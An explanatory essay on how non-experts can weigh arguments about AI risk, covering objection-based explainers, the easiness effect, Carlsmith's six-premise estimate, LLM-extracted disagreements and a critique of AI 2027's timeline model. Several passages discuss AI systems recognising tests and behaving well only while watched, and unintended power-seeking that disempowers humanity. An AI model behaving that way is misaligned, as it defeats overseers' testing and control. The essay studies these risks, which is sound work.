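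People may also defer to someone mainly because that person is well known. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises the influence of a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky treated it as virtually certain that everyone would die soon. The critic found little real argument in the post and could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it.

Someone who has only taken an estimate from others will also not know how to revise it when something happens. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, one because a survey of researchers gave that figure and the other because she has worked through the premises. When they hear about the attack on Hugging Face, she can see that it bears on premises (b) and (d), though she may misjudge how much it matters. The first person has to wait for the experts to revise their figure, and the answers in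 the newest AI Impacts survey were well over a year old when it came out.

Hardwig could reply that she is in no position to know whether she has interpreted the attack correctly. He would probably be right that she can't judge what it implies about training methods. But a person does not need specialist training to notice that an expert has misquoted a source, answered a different question or made a forecast that has already failed. Nanda estimates that when he questions everything that looks wrong to him, the other person turns out to be right about 90% of the time and to have missed something the other 10%. That is his impression from talking to other researchers, and a beginner would presumably catch fewer mistakes.

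Nanda keeps two views. One comes from the arguments he has worked through, and the other also takes into account what other people believe. He relies on the second for big decisions because he expects it to be more accurate. A reader could do the same. If she estimates the risk of catastrophe at 40% from her own reading of the premises, and knows from a survey that the median researcher says 10%, she might base her plans on about 15%. But if a friend who has seen the same survey asks what she thinks, she should say 40% and explain that this is only her own view. The 15% already reflects the survey, so the friend may count it twice if she gives that number instead.

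## Explainers arranged around the reader's objections

Vael Gates and Lukas Trötzmüller collected objections to the alignment argument from people who held them, and built an interactive guide to the argument around replies to those objections. The collection can include objections a reader would not think of on her own. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) describes how the guide works: readers mark where they disagree and can then read a reply to that objection, without having to read replies to objections they don't share.

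### A guide built from interviews

Most of the guide's content comes from interviews with 97 AI researchers. Gates conducted them in February and March 2022, according to AI Risk Discussions, the website that hosts the guide and 83 of the transcripts. In each interview, Gates described the alignment problem and asked whether the argument seemed valid. Researchers who rejected it often expected normal development to solve the problem, or developers to catch faults by testing systems before release. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems with one another too.

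Trötzmüller interviewed another 22 people from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and in which many consider AI safety a priority. He looked for members who doubted the usual arguments for existential risk from AI or the importance of working on it.

Starting from interviews makes it harder for a writer to invent weak objections and knock them down, but it also ties the guide to what people believed at the time. One of the 22 interviewees thought a computer could only repeat some expert's answer to a question as complex as when AGI will arrive. That objection is weaker now, because current models can write a forecast with reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. Another argued that the success of statistical learning is no evidence of progress on whatever else intelligence requires, and researchers still disagree about that.

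The guide's five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, the ways AI might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. Suppose a software tester opens the second chapter, reads a short argument that AI systems do not always do what people want, and marks that she disagrees. She then picks the objection closest to her own from a list, that developers will test a system before they deploy it. This takes her to a separate article with possible counter-arguments, which she can skip. One might be that a capable system could recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. She marks whether she finds the reply plausible and returns to the start of the chapter, where she can try another objection or continue.

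The table of contents shows where the reader has agreed and disagreed so far. The last page charts her answers beside the average visitor's and includes other readers' comments.

Gates and Trötzmüller wrote the guide for AI researchers and were surprised by how accessible it was to everyone else. Trötzmüller says this is because most of the classical arguments do not require detailed knowledge of current AI research. That makes the arguments easy to follow, but the tester still does not know how often systems recognise tests, which she needs to know to rate the reply.

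### Where a sceptic ends up

A sceptic can disagree in every chapter of the guide, reject every counter-argument and finish with a chart that records those responses. Trötzmüller says the goal is "not necessarily to convince" but to set out common arguments and help readers understand their own perspective.

However, the guide does little to help the tester build a sceptical case. It offers a counter-argument to her objection and goes no further. If she thinks developers could disguise their tests well enough to fool the system, she can leave a comment, but she won't learn what a well-informed sceptic would say next. She may be left thinking that every objection to the argument has an answer.

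Only readers who disagree choose an objection, so someone who accepts a chapter's argument too quickly can go on to the next chapter without seeing any objections to it. That person probably has the most to gain from reading one. The guide could help both kinds of reader with a small change, which is to show the best case against each answer right after the reader gives it.

Skeptical Science, a website that lists common arguments against human-caused climate change and answers each one, uses a similar format of objection and rebuttal. The format suits that subject because climate scientists largely agree that humans are causing climate change. In alignment, some of the objections come from researchers whose credentials match those of the people rebutting them, so the format works less well.

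Gates thought the content fairly clear and comprehensive, while Trötzmüller thought parts of the argument could be more rigorous. Both liked the interactive format but were unsure whether it was the best way to talk to people. A visitor chooses from a limited number of options and then gets a lot of text arguing against her choice. They wondered whether this might create resistance in some readers and do more harm than good. The worry is sensible, and readers' ratings could have helped to investigate it, for instance by showing whether people found counter-arguments less plausible as they read more of them, but Trötzmüller reports no such results.

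The closing comparison with other visitors is the weakest part of the design. The guide's first audience was the effective altruism and alignment communities, so the early average presumably reflected people who already took the risk seriously. One commenter suggested telling readers how many people had completed the guide. Without that number and some idea of who the visitors were, a sceptic who is far from the average learns almost nothing about whether she is wrong, though she may well feel pressure to reconsider.

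### AISafety.info's written answers

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started a much larger collection of answers at AISafety.info. Readers look up a question and follow links to related ones, without having to record a verdict. *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, an outsider's list of the material, has one group of questions headed "Not convinced?" and another headed "Why not just?" The second includes why people can't turn off an AI that misbehaves and why they can't confine it so that it has no influence on the outside world. Field's safety researchers and academics also disagreed most about the off switch, so the site at least addresses the objection that seems to matter most.

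AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes how the answers are written. The site had 280 answers at that point, with hundreds more in draft. Small teams of paid editors had improved and added to the material during two three-month fellowships, and volunteers contributed at writing events. An edit button on each answer opens the Google document behind it, where anyone can leave comments and suggestions for the editors to process. In one of these documents, the editors keep alternative phrasings of the question, a list of related questions and a scratchpad for plans. When the team asked for feedback, it listed factual and logical errors first, ahead of missing information and passages that were hard to understand.

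AISafety.info's funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, names Miles as quality control manager and Steven Kaas as leader of a remote team of five to ten editors. Mistakes are easier to correct in open documents than in a printed book. But commenters mostly come from the same community as the editors, and may be slow to notice an assumption that everyone in it shares.

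The site takes a side more openly than the guide does. In *What is this site about?*, the AISafety.info team says it wants to inform people about the risk of extinction and does not advocate any particular policy. It also says that answers should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, and that it tries to represent all the major positions where they disagree. This is a reasonable editorial rule, and it determines which disagreements readers see. They can learn that alignment researchers differ over how likely catastrophe is or which research would help. The view that the whole problem is imaginary mostly belongs to people outside the field, so the site presents it as a question to answer.

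The introductions have the same slant. AISafety.info's team opens its *Intro to AI safety* by promising to "explain and build a case" for existential risk. The team's *Community Feedback Request* describes two newer introductions for busy laypeople as "a frank presentation of our beliefs". This frankness is useful because a reader who knows she is hearing one side can look for the other. A reader can also go through twenty answers, find them unconvincing and leave as a better-informed sceptic. But the site's design gives her no way to pursue her doubts, since the link for people who remain doubtful leads to more arguments for worry.

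That link was on the home page in March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*. The headline warned that AI smarter than humans may come soon and could lead to extinction. Below it, visitors could click on "I need more arguments" or on a page about how concerned experts are. They could also question a chatbot, which the site warned them to check against its sources. The team was still adding written answers around that time. Alignment Research Feed lists one from 26 February 2026 on representation theorems, a decision theory topic that few newcomers will have asked about.

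The team has mostly measured traffic. About three years ago Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, and added that the number was little indication of the longer term. The team planned to show different versions of pages to different visitors and see which made information easier to take in and share. In AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a team member who watched two months of recordings found that most early users were the site's own developers. The March 2026 home page invited visitors to take a three-minute survey to inform the team's strategy. None of this would show whether readers had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. People might share a page widely because it is clear and accurate or just because it is alarming.

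AISafety.info gives an unusually candid account of how the project could do harm. The views it presents might be wrong or badly conceived. Readers might also come away convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to align, which could make them keener to build it. A test for this second problem would be quite easy to write, since it would only have to ask readers about both claims.

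### What gets lost when the text is short

One non-expert who responded to the soft launch tried reading the site's opening section as a complete newcomer would. The reader asked what kind of systems the site meant when it described them as growing "increasingly capable", and what they were capable of. The team replied that writing for all audiences involves trade-offs, because the text can leave gaps in the justification of its claims, become too long, or cover too little to serve as an overview.

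AISafety.info's short introduction, *A case for AI safety*, says that companies are growing AI instead of building it, and that nobody knows how the resulting systems work. It is true that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. But researchers know a good deal about how training works and a little about what happens inside trained models, and they disagree about how much this partial knowledge helps. The introduction's claim is easy to understand, but a newcomer is unlikely to notice that it leaves out this dispute. The same opening paragraph does say that experts argue over whether people will lose control of such systems.

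In *meta on the simplest case for ai catastrophe*, Linch describes an attempt to write an accessible essay without insider jargon, and thinks the ideal essay of this kind would pre-empt objections so subtly that readers would not notice. This makes for smoother reading, but readers cannot judge whether an objection has been met if they don't know about it. The interactive guide does better here, despite its one-sided replies, because the tester can at least compare her objection with the answer.

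### The easiness effect

All these projects rest on the assumption that people judge an argument better when they can understand it. Experiments on science writing give some reason to doubt this. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) summarise the work, which began with their own 2012 experiment on medical claims, in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*. Lay readers saw short arguments either full of technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Those who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgement and felt less need to consult an expert. Both versions dealt with the same complicated medical question, so readers of the easy one were no better qualified to answer it. Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*. It is related to the illusion of explanatory depth but depends on how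 a text is worded.

Later experiments produced the effect with real magazine articles as well as specially written texts, even when the information came from a source that was obviously not credible. Most of them tested claims that readers had no opinion about. But many people who open an AI explainer already have a view, so the 2021 experiment is the most relevant here.

Scharrer and colleagues recruited students at German universities who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change and who were not studying a related science. Each of the 43 in the final sample read four texts of roughly 240 words. Two supported claims that fitted their belief, for example that methane emissions caused by humans are a major cause of climate change. The other two blamed natural causes such as cycles in the sun's activity. Within each pair, one text was easy and the other was full of technical terms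 and abbreviations. The claim itself was always in plain language, and only the supporting explanation varied. The students rated the following on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Fits belief, easy text | Fits belief, difficult text | Conflicts with belief, easy text | Conflicts with belief, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
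| Confidence in judging from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to get more information, then decide alone | 5.02 | 5.63 | 5.30 | 5.33 |
| Wish to find an expert and rely on their judgement | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

When a claim fitted what the students believed, easy wording raised their confidence by about a point and lowered their wish to rely on an expert by about as much. When the claim conflicted with their beliefs, the wording had no reliable effect on either. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that a claim people disagree with reminds them how little they know, much as difficult language does.

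The figures for agreement fit this conclusion less well. Students who read an easy text that contradicted their belief moved 0.53 points towards the text's position, compared with 0.07 for the difficult version, a gap of 0.46. The gap was only slightly larger, at 0.56, for texts that matched their belief. So easy wording may also make a text more persuasive to people who disagree with it, even if it does not make them more confident. The experiment had only 43 students, too few to settle this.

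The table also suggests that much of the effect comes from jargon lowering agreement. Students who already agreed with a claim did not agree noticeably more after an easy text, but their agreement fell by half a point after a difficult one. About a third of them gave the text's difficulty as a reason for their verdict, while few mentioned ease. This reaction seems reasonable, because a reader who can't follow the reasons a text is supposed to give has received fewer reasons to be convinced.

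### Videos, and attempts at a cure

Many people will first hear the alignment argument in a video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, looked for the easiness effect in animations of about two minutes summarising studies in social and political psychology. They showed 179 non-psychology students four animated versions of either the original scientific abstracts or plain-language summaries of the same studies.

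Students who saw the plain versions rated the studies more credible (5.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56) and were more confident that they could evaluate them (3.52 compared with 3.11). Both confidence ratings are below the middle of the scale, so the average student did not feel like a competent judge even after seeing a plain version. The two groups gave similar answers about whether they could make a decision without further information or an expert's advice (3.14 and 2.92), and the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also about equally inclined to look for more on the subject. In an earlier experiment with written summaries, readers of the plain versions were more interested in seeing the full study. So the fear that simple explanations will stop people from reading further has mixed support.

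About half the time, the students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect, its causes and its dangers, and suggested ways to resist it. The video had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. Salzmann and colleagues note that videos shown to reduce other biases were usually about half an hour long and included everyday examples, and that students watching at home may not have paid attention. The sample was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a short warning at the start of an explainer probably won't help much.

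Other remedies have partly worked. When researchers told readers that a claim was controversial, easy wording had less influence on their agreement and their trust in their own decision, but it still made the text seem more credible and expert advice less necessary. Warning readers that the topic was complex also helped somewhat. In another experiment, labelling a text as disputed by independent fact-checkers made readers more sceptical and more interested in expert advice, though easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones. An alignment explainer could honestly warn readers that a claim is controversial or that the topic is complex. A fact-checking label would be hard to justify for its central claims, because fact-checkers can't settle them.

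Adding technical detail doesn't solve the problem either. Some researchers have found the opposite of the easiness effect, with readers trusting a text more when it includes references and describes its methods. Readers may therefore trust an explainer because it has many citations, even if they don't open any of them.

### What this means for explainers about alignment

No published experiment seems to have tested the easiness effect on explainers about alignment, so applying it to them is guesswork. If the 2021 results carry over, a plainly written case for worry will raise confidence most among people who are already worried. A plainly written dismissal, such as the claim that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to, will do the same for people who already think the danger is silly. Both groups would then feel surer of themselves without being any closer to agreement.

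If easy texts make readers less inclined to consult an expert, that matters less here than in medicine or climate science. Most experts will give a reader roughly the same answer about methane, but two well-qualified people may give opposite answers about the off switch. It would be more worrying if easy texts made readers less willing to hear the other side. The students in 2021 did become less interested in gathering more information when an easy text confirmed what they believed, although they still rated gathering more information above their other options.

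An explainer arranged around objections might partly protect readers from overconfidence, because each objection shows that people disagree. The interactive guide shows objections to anyone who clicks on "disagree", but it then supplies a rebuttal in the same easy language, which could restore the confidence the objection had taken away. Trötzmüller and Gates could have asked for a confidence rating before and after each counter-argument to find out whether readers end up more or less sure than they should be.

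A larger problem is that the experiments on easy wording measured how much people agreed and how confident they felt, but not how well they could tell sound arguments from flawed ones. To measure this for alignment explainers, researchers would need at least one sound argument and one flawed one, each in a plain and a technical version. The flawed argument might be that advanced AI will become conscious, resent being used and therefore turn on people. If plain wording made readers accept both arguments more readily, the explainer would be persuading them without improving their judgement. But plain wording might instead improve their judgement, because readers have to be able to follow an argument before they can notice that its conclusion depends on a machine feeling resentful.

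## Arguments written as premises and numbers that a reader can change

A reader who doubts one step of the alignment argument may not know how much that doubt should change the conclusion. If every step has a probability, she can change the one she doubts and recalculate the probability of the conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the argument in this form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research. He supplies the premises, which readers have to find for themselves in Nanda's exercises, and gives his reasons for each probability.

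### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
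3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

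In the table below, the first two columns of figures give his probability for each premise and the running product. The last column gives the final probability for a reader who is certain of that premise and accepts his other five figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Chance that events get this far | Final answer if the reader is certain of this premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
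| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. A reader who changes only the third premise's probability gets about 10% if she sets it to 80% and 2.6% if she sets it to 20%. Halving any of the six figures halves the product, but only the third and fifth are low enough to be doubled.

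If an impressive new model convinces her that companies certainly can build APS systems and certainly will want to, she can raise the first two premises to 100%, but the answer is still just under 10%. News about what AI can do will raise it further only if the news also changes her mind about whether people can control such systems.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which ones he changed. Raising the first premise to 100% would bring the total to only 7.9%, so that change alone can't explain the new estimate.

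### Why each figure depends on the ones before it

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise is the probability that power-seeking systems do enormous damage *if the first three premises are true*. He puts it that high because, if they are true, developers are probably building systems that would seek power and are tempted to release them anyway. A reader who forgets the condition will probably give a much lower figure, because she will also consider futures in which nobody builds such systems. The first three figures already account for those futures, so she would count them twice.

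This mistake can make her answer far too low. Suppose she agrees with Carlsmith about everything but writes down the chance that events get as far as each premise (65%, 52%, 21% and so on down the third column). Multiplying those six numbers gives her about 0.003%, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than his answer.

Even someone who avoids this mistake will get an unstable result. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He published the numbers because he thinks they communicate his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people disagree productively.

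Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to their comments and lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections in a table. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. Although they considered the same six premises, their overall estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A non-expert can find the premise on which two reviewers differ most and read what each wrote about it, which is more useful than comparing only their totals.

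### Do long lists give low answers?

Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a cautious probability and multiplying the probabilities together. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith cites him and lists three ways the fallacy could affect his own estimate.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can make the conclusion seem less likely than it is, for three reasons. First, readers may not imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. Second, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% from six premises and at most 28% from twelve, even if the twelve are the same six with each split in two. Third, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a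 dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith accepts this and says he would probably add one or two percentage points for such cases.

To guard against the second problem, he rewrote the argument with only three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each premise is that things will go well. These checks are worth copying, but they are weaker than they look because he already knew the result from his six premises and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in those terms.

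Soares also thinks it may be more natural to treat the danger as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the draft, had a similar complaint. He thought the report was framed around avoiding catastrophe, when it could have asked how likely people are to reach a situation where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing could bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates.

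The way an argument is framed can greatly change the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safe outcome requires four things: researchers find an alignment method that works, every leading company uses it, testers catch systems that only pretend to behave, and governments stop anyone reckless. A person who gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, gets a 41% chance of safety and so a 59% chance of catastrophe. If the same person gives 80% to each of Carlsmith's six premises, she gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. She can't consistently hold both views, so she has to work out which figures she doesn't believe.

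She also has to ask whether all four things are necessary. If people can notice a failure and repair it, one missing safeguard will not be fatal. Carlsmith gives this possibility a lot of weight, which is one reason his figure for premise 5 is only 40%. He also replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that a possible bias in one method does not make another method better. Someone who skips the premises and guesses the total still makes assumptions about each step, but they are harder for anyone to examine.

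### What a neat list can hide

Carlsmith supports some of the six figures much more fully than others, though the table doesn't show this. He discusses the second to fifth at length. The 65% for the first comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research and opinions that the report does not discuss. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for the sixth. A reader can spend little time on the sixth, because it hardly affects the answer unless she thinks that premise is quite unlikely. She would do well to use her own figure for the first, as Carlsmith suggests.

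A single premise may also contain several claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with claims that it examines separately. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. A system would need this knowledge to behave well only during testing, but Carlsmith's list has no separate premise for it. A reader could give premise 3 a probability without noticing that they had taken a position on this claim. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, but people's reluctance to give very high probabilities would then lower the final probability further.

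In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader pointed out that defining the risk narrowly gives a low number and may falsely reassure people. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so it is a mistake to quote his 5% as the chance that AI ruins the future.

### Finding where two speakers part ways

Few people publish their views as numbered premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use language models to find the premises in ordinary conversation. Their paper first appeared in December 2025, and a version from September 2026 extends it. They analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series in which many well-known AI researchers and executives have appeared, and sorted premises into five types:

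- *factual*: what is or was the case
- *forecast*: what will happen
- *causal*: what leads to what
- *definitional*: what a word covers
- *evaluative*: what is good or bad

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarise what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They also add premises that the guest seems to rely on without stating. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these unstated premises. At each stage, a third model, from OpenAI, compares the two answers and makes the final decision.

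The models next pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and check whether the same person could hold both. If not, they search for premises that contradict each other. They label a contradiction a root if it doesn't depend on any of the others, so a reader who wants to understand the dispute can start there.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are effectively zero and 99%. LeCun's extracted conclusion is that people exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI and can manage them by developing the technology gradually and building countermeasures. Yampolskiy's is that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven contradictions, three of them roots:

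| Root question | LeCun's premise | Yampolskiy's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast) | Superintelligence will emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people |
| Can good AI systems undo the damage done by bad ones? (causal) | Many groups will build AI, and the good systems can fight the rogue ones | An existential risk gives no second chance |
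| Does the history of countermeasures apply? (factual) | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | An existential risk gives no second chance |

This is much more useful than the two percentages because it shows that both men want to avoid extinction and that much of their disagreement is about whether people could recover from a failure. But the extract still needs a critical reading. The second and third roots rely on the same premise from Yampolskiy, so they may be less independent than the label suggests. And even if he is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, it doesn't follow that catastrophe is 99% likely, just as a bridge isn't likely to collapse merely because nobody can guarantee that it never will. He would need a premise about how likely an eventual failure is, and the extracted argument doesn't include one.

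Koçak and colleagues checked whether the models had extracted the arguments accurately, but did not judge whether any premise was true or any argument sound. Two doctoral students learned the system of premises, extracted arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, after the method had been revised, they reviewed a new set of 200 arguments from the same summaries. They found no invented content and accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation.

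This result is encouraging for one stage of the process. But the students worked from summaries written by language models, so they could not have noticed if a summary distorted the interview. They also did not check the later stages, in which the models decide which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots. A reader who cares about a particular pair would need to check the transcripts.

Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% really contradicted each other. They then compared the types of premise that speakers used with the types that they disagreed about:

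| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. Speakers used many facts but seldom disagreed about them. They also disagreed about values less than would be expected from how often they used value judgments as premises. Values were a more common source of disagreement in the debate about AI companions, though that sample was small.

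This does not show that the two sides agree on the facts, because the method counts a factual disagreement only if two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. LeCun points out that engineers made jet engines safe over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy points out that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Both are right, and their choice of facts is part of the disagreement. A non-expert who checks every fact in both interviews might find few errors and still have to decide which comparison fits AI.

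### A growth curve that always reaches infinity

Carlsmith's calculation can be done by hand, but the forecast behind *AI 2027* needs a computer. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Its appendices include a model for forecasting when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

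*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines AI 2027's timeline model. The simpler of the model's two methods builds on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and compares them with people. An AI system has an 80% *time horizon* of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The method starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

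Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the doubling time stays the same. In the other, which they call *superexponential*, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. If T is the first doubling time and *a* is the reduction, the total time for *n* doublings is:

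T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As *n* grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T ÷ a. With these figures, that limit is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore doubles an unlimited number of times within 45 months and becomes infinite at that point.

The starting point hardly matters. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about six weeks of work, or roughly 250 hours, would be enough for a superhuman coder. The table shows how long it takes to get there, leaving out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research:

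| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | about 46 | 17 years | just under 45 months |

An AI system that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, yet on the second curve it would become a superhuman coder only about 15 months later than a system that could already do 15-minute tasks. When a Reddit user ran the actual simulation with a 15-nanosecond starting point, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035 because the simulation also included the slower curves.

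titotal does not think this makes the curve invalid, since a formula that eventually breaks down can be a good approximation for a while. But he thought a curve this strange needed strong evidence, and he found very little. The 10% had a large effect on the result, but the forecasters hadn't explained why they chose it and had allowed for no uncertainty about it. He also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

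### What the code revealed

The write-up described the curve in one sentence, without an equation. Because the AI Futures Project had published the code, titotal could confirm that the code used the formula above and then test what the formula implied. The code also revealed problems that readers could not have found from the text alone.

titotal found one mismatch between the write-up and the code in the more complicated method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred. The write-up describes fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI will reach the level of the best human. Nothing in the code used this calculation. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the fitted curve implied. Lifland said the curve had "informed" the dates. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point. He apologised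 and corrected himself after finding a table of the dates that he had missed, but he still thought the write-up was misleading.

He found another problem by running the model backwards. The model assumes that AI tools already speed up AI research and will speed it up more over time. When run back to 2022, it implied that AI progress was now about 66% faster than it had been then. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

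### What the forecasters conceded and disputed

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team admitted "a few outright errors" and agreed that the poor fit with the past came largely from a bug. Fixing that bug alone pushed the median arrival date back about nine months. The team also made changes in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, these moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

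In their first reply, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that the critique would not change their median much. Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. A reader who saw only the first exchange could have concluded that the audit had found nothing important.

The team kept the superexponential curve. Lifland admitted that the original case for it was underdeveloped, but he now thinks it deserved more weight than the 45% it got. He argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that a horizon can become infinite after a finite amount of progress only if its growth accelerates. He also thinks that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because very long tasks all depend on the same ability to plan and correct mistakes.

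titotal had already rejected the first argument, since an infinite horizon would literally mean succeeding at tasks that take a person forever. Even if Lifland is right about the distant end of the curve, it does not follow that each doubling should take 10% less time now. His second argument is more relevant to the near future, but it needs evidence about how AI systems learn long tasks, and checking his code can't provide that.

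They also disagree about what such a model is for. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on what he calls a shoddy toy model. The team replies that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school does have to assume something about AI. But a model can make an intuition look better supported than it is, especially to a reader who sees the graphs but not the guesses behind them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, welcomes the audit but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

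In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that covers the period from the automation of coding to superintelligence. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. Titotal found the bug in the part of the old model that dealt with this speedup. Readers can now run the new model on an interactive website without reading any code, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

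### Who could have done the audit

titotal calls himself "certainly no expert" on AI. He knew how to build and test computer models, and the code was only about 300 lines long. He did the work in his spare time and doesn't say how many hours it took, but the critique is almost as long as the write-up it examines, includes about a dozen of his own graphs and followed weeks of correspondence with the team. Few non-experts could do this or would want to.

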